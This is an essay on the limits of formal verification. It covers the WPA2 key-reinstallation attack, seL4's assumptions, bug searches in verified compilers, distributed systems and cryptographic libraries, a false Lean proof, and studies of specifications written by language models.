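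Warsaw illustrates the scheme but is not an example of a failed proof. The accident report mentions no formal verification of the braking software, and it describes the spoilers and reversers as doing what their conditions required. Even a correct proof that the software met those conditions for every combination of sensor readings would not have kept the aircraft on the runway.

### WPA2: two proofs and the gap between them

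The Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 did have proofs. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages, in what is called the four-way handshake. Both already share a secret, which on a home network comes from the password. The access point sends a random number, the device replies with its own, and each side combines the two numbers with the shared secret to compute a fresh session key. In the third message, the access point sends a second key for broadcast traffic, and in the fourth, the device confirms that it has everything. The device then installs the session key, which means it starts encrypting with it.

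According to Vanhoef's 2017 slides for the paper *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, researchers had separately proved that the session key stays secret and that the encryption protocol is secure, and nobody had found an attack other than password guessing in over a decade. In the paper itself, Vanhoef and Piessens broke the confidentiality of the traffic without learning the key.

Their attack exploits a provision for lost messages. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third again, and the device reinstalls the same session key when it receives it. Installing a key resets the counter that numbers packets. An attacker who holds back the fourth message and passes on the repeated third one can therefore make the device reuse packet numbers with the same key.

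Reusing a number is fatal to this kind of encryption. The key and the packet number together determine a string of bits k, the keystream, and the device encrypts a packet p by combining it bit by bit with k (written ⊕, which gives 1 where the two bits differ). Two packets with the same number get the same keystream:

c<sub>1</sub> = p<sub>1</sub> ⊕ k and c<sub>2</sub> = p<sub>2</sub> ⊕ k, so c<sub>1</sub> ⊕ c<sub>2</sub> = p<sub>1</sub> ⊕ p<sub>2</sub>.

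The keystream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess the content of one packet can work out the other. Guessing is often easy because so much network traffic is standard. According to the white paper *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, this lets an attacker decrypt packets under one of WPA2's encryption modes, and both decrypt and inject them under two others.

Both theorems were true. The session key stayed secret, and the encryption was secure as long as no packet number was reused with the same key. The handshake had no postcondition that guaranteed this precondition, because the model used in its proof covered how the two sides agree on a key but not when a device installs it. Nobody had written down the domain assumption that each key is installed only once, and an attacker could make it false.

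A more detailed model may not have been enough to expose the fault. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* (2020) presents models that include the behaviour the attack exploits. The researchers checked them with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols, against the security properties listed in the Wi-Fi standard, and the vulnerable models violated none of these properties. Tamarin reported a violation only when the researchers added a further property, and enforcing that property stopped the attacks. So the list of properties was incomplete as well as the earlier model, and repairing only one of them would have left the attack undetected.

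Vendors patched their products after the disclosure in 2017, but for almost three years there was no formal argument that the patches worked. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger provided one in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). They modelled the four-way handshake, the handshake for broadcast keys, a sleep mode in which devices also receive keys, and data encryption together to capture how these parts interact. They describe their model as the first detailed enough to detect the key-reinstallation attacks. In this model, the patched protocol met its claimed guarantees.

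That proof has an environment model too. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) slightly changes the model of Cremers and colleagues by allowing the attacker to compromise low-entropy keys, which are those that come from common passwords. With the same protocol and tool, the analysis then also finds an attack that the original had not shown, in which the attacker uses an identifier sent out by the access point to test guesses at the password. Security researchers already knew that weak passwords were a danger to WPA2, but the case shows that a single assumption can hide an attack from a formal analysis.

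Work on the successor protocol is more favourable to formal methods. *What a Mesh* (2026) presents two formal models of how devices authenticate each other under WPA3, one of the communication between devices and one of what happens inside a device. The researchers found previously unrecognised vulnerabilities in the specification, and what they learned from one model helped them correct the other. People writing a model have to decide questions that a prose standard leaves open, and they find some of the faults at that stage.

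### seL4: a published list of assumptions

Researchers verifying the seL4 kernel knew about the gap and wrote it down. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps all other programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) proved that their kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, behaves only in ways that an abstract specification allows. The theorem covers every sequence of calls a program could make to the kernel, so no such sequence can crash it or make it overrun a buffer. They wrote about 200,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, more than 20 for each line of C.

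The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Designing and writing the kernel had taken a little over two person-years. The attempt to prove the code correct also exposed 144 defects in it.

Later work extended the result. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) showed for one Arm version that the compiled machine code matches the C, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. In the same year, Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for suitably configured systems, meaning that programs the configuration separates cannot pass information to each other through the kernel.

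The seL4 project publishes the assumptions behind its proofs. These include that the hardware works as its manual describes, that the small amount of hand-written assembly code is correct, that the boot code sets up the machine properly, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Devices that write directly to memory must be switched off or controlled by other means. The noninterference proof also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information could flow, an assumption the project says does not hold for real machines.

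Time is the main omission from these environment models. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that different programs share. When one program fills part of the cache, it pushes out another program's data, and the second program can detect this because its next reads take longer. This reveals a little about what the first program was doing, even though it never wrote to memory that the second can read. Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in January 2018, uses such timing differences. Processors predict which way a program will branch and start executing that branch early. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor read secret data, then recover the secret by timing memory reads.

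The noninterference theorem still holds because its model has no clock. Two runs can look the same to an observer in the model even if one takes longer, so the proof does not limit what the duration reveals. Timing channels were already known when Spectre appeared in 2018, and readers of the proof's list of assumptions knew that it did not rule them out.

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser, 2019) added defences to an experimental version of the kernel. This version gives each security domain its own share of the caches where the hardware allows it, and clears the remaining state whenever the processor switches between domains. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, which would itself leak information, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time has passed before it runs the next domain. The defences closed many channels, but existing processors offered no way to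 clear some parts of their internal state, and software could not make up for that.

In 2023, *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, by Sison, Buckley and colleagues, stated time protection as a mathematical property and proved it for a generic model of an operating system. A companion paper by Buckley and colleagues formalised the defences and the hardware they depend on in a way that can connect to the existing seL4 proofs. Both results are about models, and neither extends the guarantee to the timing of the kernel's C code. Both also assume that the processor separates or resets everything that affects timing. This is a narrower assumption than the absence of timing channels, and hardware designers can act on it, but no proof about software can establish it.

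seL4's published assumptions may not hold on every machine, but an engineer building on the kernel can check each one against the machine they are using. Device makers who relied on the WPA2 proofs had no comparable warning about key installation.

### An older argument

Philosophers and computer scientists were debating the general point long before any of these proofs existed. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith gives the example of an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith argues that every program relies on a model of its subject, and that every model leaves things out, since otherwise it would be as complicated as the world. The program still acts in the real world, including the parts its model omits. A correctness proof relates the program to a specification,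 and both are written in terms of the model. No comparable theory covers how the model relates to the world, so Smith thinks "correct" is a misleading word for what such a proof establishes.

James Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that algorithms are logical objects that people can prove theorems about, whereas a running program is a physical process, and claims about it rest on evidence that can always turn out to be incomplete. A proof may show how a program behaves on an abstract machine whose rules hold by definition, but it takes evidence to establish whether a physical computer follows those rules. Fetzer concluded that program verification cannot, even in theory, guarantee how a program will perform.

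The article angered verification researchers. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that had printed it, accusing Fetzer of misrepresenting their field and the editors of failing to have the paper properly reviewed. They held that nobody in the field imagined a proof could guarantee the behaviour of hardware. Avra Cohn, who had worked on verifying a microprocessor called Viper, was calmer in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). She wrote that proofs can only be about descriptions of a physical device and of the intentions behind it, not the device or intentions themselves, and that any description of a device will be inaccurate in some respects.

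Cohn accepts nearly everything Fetzer says about physical machines, and adds that proofs cannot cover intentions either. They disagree about how much these limits matter. Fetzer's argument applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge, which also describe idealised steel. Engineers still do these calculations, but they also measure how closely real steel matches the ideal and add a margin. A proof about software is useful under the same conditions, though a margin is harder to provide because one wrong bit can change everything a program does.

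The argument slightly favours testing, because a test runs on the actual machine and so samples the real environment along with the code. A single run can therefore expose the overflow in Java's absolute-value function, which the proof over mathematical integers missed. A tester still has to think of the input, and nobody can run enough landings in a storm to cover every combination of wind and water. But when an environment model is wrong in a way that nobody suspects, running the system is one of the few ways to find out.

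Smith and Fetzer show that a sound proof can always coexist with a failure in the world, and the case reports describe how this happens. Neither shows how often it happens. The Warsaw case is known because an aircraft crashed, and the WPA2 case because someone broke the protocol. Investigators do not write reports on landings in which the shock absorbers compressed on time. Cases found through failures will make false assumptions look common, and they don't provide the total number of verified systems needed to calculate a rate. An estimate would need a set of verified systems chosen before anyone knew which had failed, a comparable search for faults in each, and a record of whether each fault lay in the proved code, the specification or the environment model.

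## Bug searches in formally verified software

Bug searches come closer than case reports to the sample needed to estimate a failure rate, because they include systems whether or not anyone finds a bug in them, while case reports start from a failure. Since 2011, researchers have searched a C compiler, three distributed systems, a compression library and a pair of cryptographic libraries, all at least partly verified. Their methods and effort differed too much for their bug counts to be turned into a failure rate, but they did record where the bugs were.

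### Eleven compilers and one proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs.

Each program Csmith generates ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the others, that compiler was probably at fault. The researchers didn't need to know the correct checksum in advance, but each program had to have only one. C makes this difficult because its standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer,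 and lets the compiler choose in 52 more. Csmith analyses each program while generating it and adds run-time checks, so that the checksum doesn't depend on any of these behaviours.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

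The first mistranslation they found in CompCert came from a function that returns the value of

−1 <= (1 && x).

The function should return 1, because (1 && x) is always 0 or 1 in C and −1 is smaller than both. CompCert's version returned 0 because it used an unsigned comparison instead of a signed one, and in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the compiler's front end, which processes the source code before the proved part runs. Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types.

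Two more bugs came from the environment model. CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction stores this number as a negative value in a signed 16-bit field, which goes no lower than −32,768. The processor model had no such limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject the number, so the build failed instead of producing a faulty program. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes in CompCert but didn't say which part of the compiler they came from.

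"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports no mistranslations in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program, after about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert. Every other compiler tested had such bugs in its middle end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations in any part.

This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof, because the same tool searched verified and unverified compilers. Its main limit is that Csmith could not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so the search could not find bugs in how CompCert handles these.

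### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. IronFleet and Verdi run copies of a service on several machines and make them behave like a single server, even if some machines crash. Chapar stores data on several machines and guarantees that anyone who sees an update can also see the earlier updates it depends on. IronFleet's developers proved it correct in Dafny, and the other two teams used the proof assistant Coq. Each system has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof.

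The researchers read the code and specifications, then tested the systems with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds software unusual or damaged input. Their fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They spent more than eight months on this and searched specifically for errors in the protocols the machines use to coordinate.

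"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Two more were in specifications and three in verification tools.

A typical shim-layer bug was in how Verdi saved its state. After every 1,000 events, Verdi wrote a snapshot to disk, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely written, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite a newer value with an older one.

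One of the eleven bugs shows that proved code can still crash. A Verdi function collects the log entries that a server missed while offline, calling itself once for each entry. Verdi's developers had proved this function correct in Coq, but when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the program ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover how much memory the function needed. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this bug to the runtime. Of the other ten, nine were in the shim code, and one came from a standard OCaml library that the shim used.

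### A specification that allowed repeated requests

The more important specification bug was in IronFleet. A client that gets no reply must resend its request, because the server may not have received it. If the request is "add one to the counter" and the server carries it out twice, the counter is wrong. IronFleet's code prevents this by numbering each client's requests and ignoring repeats, but its specification did not require the code to do so.

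To demonstrate the omission, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable the check for repeats, and Dafny still verified the program. They then combined the server's specification with that of a small counter application that comes with IronFleet, and proved in Dafny that a single operation could leave the counter in any state. Testing the original server could not have revealed the omission, because the server ignored repeats correctly.

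IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not guarantee that each request would be carried out exactly once, but they did not accept that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission, that the consistency property they had proved does not, as they understand the term, include this guarantee, and that applications could filter out repeats themselves. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues reply that applications generally expect the guarantee. The specification is therefore unfaithful for users who need the guarantee, though it may be adequate for others.

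The second specification bug was in a test program for Chapar that was meant to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. Inside a branch that ran only if the post existed, the program checked again that the post existed, so the check could never fail.

One of the tool bugs could make IronFleet's build system accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The build tool read Dafny's output, which began with a count of the errors found. If the underlying prover crashed, the count could still be zero, and the crash message appeared on a later line. The tool stopped reading after the count, so it reported success and built the program. Fonseca and colleagues found this bug because IronFleet came with mismatched library files that made the prover crash. None of the tool bugs was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

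The researchers found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems. They also reviewed a year's worth of bug reports, 555 in total, for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have more features and far more users. The difference in protocol bugs is still suggestive, since the researchers had deliberately searched for them.

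They argue that a proof requires developers to describe the behaviour twice, once in the code and once in the specification. A mistake in the code goes undetected only if another mistake, in the specification or verifier, hides it. Shim code has no second description, so a single mistake there is enough to cause an undetected fault.

### A compression library that restores its input

The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 search of this kind on lean-zip, De Moura's example of AI-written verified software. The blogger removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to an existing C library, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent without revealing that it had been verified. The agent wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It also ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, with tools that detect invalid memory access,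 for a total of 105,823,818 runs.

These runs exposed no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did expose one in Lean's runtime. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, and it calculates this sum in 64 bits. If n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this by giving a false size for its contents. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it also affected other Lean programs.

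The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. A header can list a data size of several exabytes, and the parser tries to reserve that much memory without checking the file's actual size. The program runs out of memory and stops. The bug did not contradict any proof, because no theorems covered the parser.

The main theorem concerns compressing data and restoring it. Write C(x, ℓ) for the result of compressing data x at level ℓ, and D for decompression. For every level and all data shorter than 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, about a gigabyte,

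D(C(x, ℓ)) = x.

This rules out any data loss when D decompresses the output of C. But the theorem also holds for two functions that compress nothing. If C(x, ℓ) = x and D(y) = y, then D(C(x, ℓ)) = D(x) = x. The theorem also doesn't require C to write a format that other programs can read. And it constrains D only on the output of C, although people often use a decompressor on files that other software made.

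A second theorem could close this gap by showing that lean-zip follows DEFLATE, the compression standard behind ZIP and gzip files. It is unclear whether the project has such a theorem. The blogger says the proofs cover DEFLATE but prints only the round-trip theorem. The project's README, kim-em's *lean-zip*, describes the library's features and does not mention proofs.

Such a theorem is possible in principle. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal specification of DEFLATE in Coq in a separate project. He notes that nobody can verify the specification, because the DEFLATE standard is written in prose. He therefore tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a collection of files for testing compressors. A proof that software conforms to the standard would thus depend on tests of the specification.

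The fuzzing could not answer the question either, because the tools could detect crashes and invalid memory access, which a function that returns its input unchanged would never cause. Exchanging files with an ordinary zlib library would have exposed such a function immediately, but the blogger had removed the links to that library.

### libcrux: what counts as verified

The searches so far led to little argument about the facts, apart from the disagreement over IronFleet's specification. A search of libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the firm Cryspen, led to a public quarrel. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in them, eleven of them new. He places nine in unverified code and four in formal specifications and proofs. (Some accounts call the firm CE Labs.)

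One of the nine is in hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. As in WPA2, no two messages under the same key may share a number. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, reports that hpke-rs stored this number in 32 bits and compared it with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. After 2<sup>32</sup> messages, about 4.3 billion, the counter in the released software returned to zero and the numbers began to repeat. An ordinary test is unlikely to send that many messages.

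Formal verification does seem designed to catch bugs like this counter overflow, although Symbolic Software argues otherwise. Verifiers such as SPARK's routinely check for integer overflow, and an attempt to prove that the counter never overflows would have failed. The bug got through because nobody had applied a verifier to this code.

### The wrong rounding constant

The clearest of the four errors in specifications and proofs concerns ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and saves space by rounding some of them to d bits. To restore a number y, the receiver multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2<sup>d</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the remainder:

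⌊(3329y + 2<sup>d−1</sup>) / 2<sup>d</sup>⌋.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* shows that the formal specification used 1,664 instead of 2<sup>d−1</sup> in decompression. Someone had apparently copied the constant from compression, where it is correct because the divisor is 3,329. With d = 4, the specification turns 0 into 104 instead of 0, and 1 into 312 instead of 208.

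The constant is wrong, but the post slightly overstates the error. It claims that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all the values of d it lists, including 11. For d = 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. For example, both give 0 when y = 0, because 1,664 and 1,024 are both less than the divisor, 2,048.

The library's Rust code used the right formula, so users got correct results and no test of the code could reveal the error in the specification. Trying to prove that the code met the specification should have revealed it, because the two disagreed. But the build settings made the verifier, F*, accept that part of the code without checking its proofs, which is called admitting the module. The specification had contained the wrong constant since August 2024.

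The correct code does not meet the wrong definition, so an attempt to complete the proofs would have failed and somebody would have had to find out why. This contradicts Symbolic Software's claim that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code was correct against the wrong definition. IronFleet's specification, by contrast, was too weak but did not conflict with the code, so the proof succeeded and the omission stayed hidden.

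The other errors of this kind also involve claims that nobody had proved. One ML-KEM specification leaves out an encryption step. A lemma in the same library falsely states that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, and the default build did not check its proof.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports another error, in the specification of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A function that should multiply x by y multiplies x by itself, so "3 times 0" gives 9. F* did not detect the error because the file hides this definition from the solver and instead gives the solver unproved rules about multiplication that contradict it, including that anything times zero is zero.

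Symbolic Software says this makes every proof that relies on those rules unsound, which seems too strong as long as the definition stays hidden. A proof that uses only the rules is about ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does. But someone who also used the definition could prove anything.

### Reply and rejoinder

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded to the first findings on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He explained that Cryspen had verified many of libcrux's core modules but not the whole library, which was still in pre-release. He attributed the bugs he discussed to unverified code and took responsibility for one of them, a fallback for processors that lack a particular instruction. He wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code.

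He also describes HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F* code that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code that connects the library to different platforms, which is only about 1,800 lines long. This is the developers' own account, not an independent search, but it agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found.

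Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM errors in response, and the ML-DSA error a week later. By April, *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) had reported sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Bhargavan accepts that unverified code needs careful testing and review, and said Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely. In March, Cryspen merged fixes for two bugs in the ML-DSA signature check and credited the discoverer. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes*, a third-party security advisory, lists several more fixed bugs, including a crash on decryption errors that Symbolic Software had reported.

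Bhargavan and Symbolic Software disagree about which code Cryspen had verified. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. Symbolic Software reports that the default settings skip the slow modules and that no automated run includes them, even though the documentation listed one of them as fully verified. Bhargavan's earlier slides, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, describe libcrux as having formally verified implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Symbolic Software, the build accepted without proof the top-level ML-DSA code for signing and checking signatures.

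Whether the four errors refute Bhargavan's claim depends on what "verified code" means. None of them shows a program giving a wrong result after F* had checked a complete proof of it. Two are false specifications that conflict with correct code, one is a false lemma whose proof nobody ran, and one is a false definition that the solver never used. His claim therefore holds if "verified code" means only code with a complete, checked proof. But a customer who read the status file would have believed that Cryspen had proofs it did not have. That is Kobeissi's main complaint, and I think he is right about it.

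Kobeissi and Bhargavan both have a commercial interest in the outcome. Kobeissi heads Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits and in May 2026 released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs. Bhargavan co-founded Cryspen. Anyone can check the bugs in the public code, so these interests matter more for claims about how serious the bugs are or how each side behaved. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and later adopted the same fixes. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* doubts Kobeissi's good faith and sees nothing wrong with Cryspen's conduct. Bhargavan has since conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

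Kobeissi also examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F* for verification. In *Verification Facade* (2026), he presents five programs built to exploit gaps in the translation. Each compiles, passes functional tests and translates without a warning, yet has a security flaw. He wrote these flaws himself rather than finding them in Cryspen's libraries, so they show what kinds of flaws can get past hax but not how often this happens.

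### A false theorem in Lean

A proof checker can also accept a falsehood because of a fault outside its core. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a flaw in Lean that let the firm's researchers "prove" the theorem in a few lines. They found the flaw while trying out an AI code-review method with GPT-5.6.

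Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, with the native_decide command, by compiling and running it and accepting the result. The two methods should always agree, but when the researchers asked for a one-byte piece of a string at an enormously high position, the logical definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole string. Together, these results let the researchers prove in Lean that an empty string equals a non-empty one. They could then derive any statement from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

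The flaw was in the compiled version of a string function. Trail of Bits stresses that it was not in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. With native_decide, the kernel takes the compiled answer as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. Users can see this by listing the axioms behind a theorem, and the false proof had an extra one.

The flaw affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and corrected the disagreement between the two answers within five days.

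Trail of Bits recommends independent checkers as a safeguard but does not report running one on the false proof, so there is no evidence that any of them caught it. A checker that accepted the same axiom would also have accepted the proof. A second checker therefore helps here only if its user restricts which axioms a proof may use.

### Where the bugs were

The table below shows where researchers located the bugs in each search. It leaves out the CompCert crashes because Yang and colleagues did not say where they arose. A dash means that the researchers reported no bugs in that place.

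| Software and source | Method | Specification, model or proof text | Unverified code | Verifier and its tools | Runtime or library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | Random programs, about six years of processor time | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | Code review and testing, more than eight months | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 105.8 million fuzzing runs | – | 1 | – | 1 |
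| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | Audit of code, specifications and proofs | 4 | 9 | – | – |
| Lean (Trail of Bits) | AI-assisted code review | – | – | – | 1 |

Nobody in these searches reported a component giving a wrong result that a complete proof, checked by a verifier, had ruled out. The evidence is strongest for CompCert, because Yang and colleagues compared it with ten unverified compilers. There was no such comparison for lean-zip. Teams that verify their software may also be more careful programmers than most, in which case their care, rather than the proofs, prevented some of the bugs.

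The 105.8 million fuzzing runs provide little evidence about some kinds of error. If the inputs were independent and random, that many runs would have about a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects one input in 35 million. Fuzzers build on earlier inputs, so this estimate does not directly apply to them. Even with random inputs, it would cover only faults that the tools can recognise when they occur.

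Testing can find a bug only if there is some way to tell that a result is wrong. Crashes are easy to recognise, and Csmith's users could also recognise wrong answers by comparing results across compilers. Neither method helps if the program behaves correctly and only its specification is wrong, as in IronFleet and the ML-KEM rounding formula. Such an error becomes dangerous when somebody later changes the code and relies on the proof to catch mistakes.

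Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a tool that tests specifications by disabling random statements in the code and running the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may not require what those statements did. In three IronFleet functions, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the check for repeated requests without making the proof fail. The developers had to choose which functions to modify, since an undirected search could take far longer.

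Such a tool can show that a specification permits some behaviour, but somebody still has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable, as with IronFleet's repeated requests.

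## Experiments: how well language models write specifications

Only users can say whether a specification matches their intent, and researchers can't ask them about thousands of specifications. So researchers test language models on tasks with known answers, such as programming exercises that come with a trusted solution, and check the specifications against those answers instead. The results depend heavily on how they measure a match.

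### Measuring without the user

Preconditions and postconditions can each be too strict or too loose. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) calls a clause correct if it accepts right behaviour and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour.

| | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | admits every input the program should handle | rejects inputs on which the program fails |
| Postcondition | accepts right outputs | rejects wrong outputs |

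A postcondition that allows any result is correct because it accepts all right behaviour, but incomplete because it rejects no wrong behaviour. Other researchers call a specification "complete" if it accepts all right behaviour and "sound" if it rejects all wrong behaviour, so the same postcondition can be "incomplete" in one paper and "complete" in another.

The easiest check to run looks for contradictions. A tool inserts a false statement at some point in the program and runs the verifier. If the verifier proves the statement, either the program can never reach that point or the assumptions contradict each other, since contradictory assumptions prove anything. This check catches a precondition that no input satisfies, but it misses an empty postcondition because an empty postcondition contradicts nothing.

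Program mutation makes small changes to the code, such as replacing < with ≤, and runs the verifier on each changed version, or mutant. The score is the share of mutants that fail to verify. Some mutants behave like the original, so even an exact specification may score below 100%. The method also treats the original program as correct, so a specification that accurately describes a bug gets a high score.

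Output mutation, the method that exposed the gap in the "common elements" specification, alters the code's outputs rather than the code and checks whether the postcondition rejects them. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2024) was an early study to judge model-written postconditions by whether they accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. One of its requests, to remove duplicates from a list, didn't specify whether to keep one copy. GPT-4 wrote two postconditions that fitted the wording, but only one matched what the developer wanted. Output mutation needs a trusted source of right outputs, and it misses any fault in a branch that no test input reaches.

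Proof coverage shows which lines a proof depended on. When an SMT solver proves a statement, it can report a set of facts about the program that are enough for the proof. If a line contributes nothing to that set, a programmer could change it in any way and the proof would still succeed, so the specification does not constrain that line. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen developed a version of this for model checking in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (2016).

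Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, built a proof-coverage tool for Dafny. It distinguishes lines that help prove a postcondition, lines used only for side checks such as array bounds, and lines that no proof uses. They compared its verdicts with human reviewers' labels for 252 programs written by GPT-4 and PaLM-2. In its better configuration, the tool flagged 13 of the 34 postconditions that the reviewers had labelled weak, and it flagged no strong ones. Its precision for strong postconditions was 0.90, but labelling every postcondition strong would have scored 0.84, because most were strong.

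The method misses some cases because a proof can use every line and still establish very little. ProofPulse also reports "for all" statements as unused even when the proof needs them, because Dafny's coverage data leave out such statements.

### Changing the case of a letter

The Java method changeCase swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it:

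- precondition: the input is between 'A' and 'z';
- postcondition: if the input is a lowercase letter, the result is between 'A' and 'Z'.

OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts the specification. The precondition admits 58 characters: the 52 letters and the six punctuation marks between 'Z' and 'a' in the character table. The postcondition permits 26 results for each of the 26 lowercase letters, though only one is correct, and any result for the other 32 characters. A method that always returned 'Q' would therefore also verify. The precondition is too strong, because it excludes characters such as '+' and '~', which the method handles correctly.

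Misu and colleagues first scored this specification with program mutation, using the formula of an earlier benchmark called FormalBench and 33 mutants.

| Specification of changeCase | Share of mutants that fail to verify |
|---|---|
| Empty postcondition | 0.09 |
| The model's specification | 0.36 |
| The same without its precondition | 0.39 |
| Exact postcondition for every branch | 0.94 |

The score ranks the specifications sensibly, but it doesn't show what to repair. Removing the bad precondition fixes one of the two faults but raises the score by only 0.03. That rise is accidental, because it comes from one mutant in which OpenJML cannot prove a range check. The empty specification scores 0.09 because of the same kind of failure. The exact specification scores only 0.94 because two mutants behave like the original program.

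Spec-Harness is a tool that scores the two clauses separately. It replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes one input x and one output y. With precondition P and postcondition Q, it then asks OpenJML to prove

P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y),

and separately to prove the negation. Only a proof counts, and the tool leaves out any pair that OpenJML cannot decide either way. For changeCase, the specification accepts the right output 'B' for the input 'b'. It also accepts 'C', which lowers the postcondition's completeness. The precondition rejects the input '+', which lowers the precondition's correctness. An engineer or an AI agent can see from this which clause to tighten and which to loosen.

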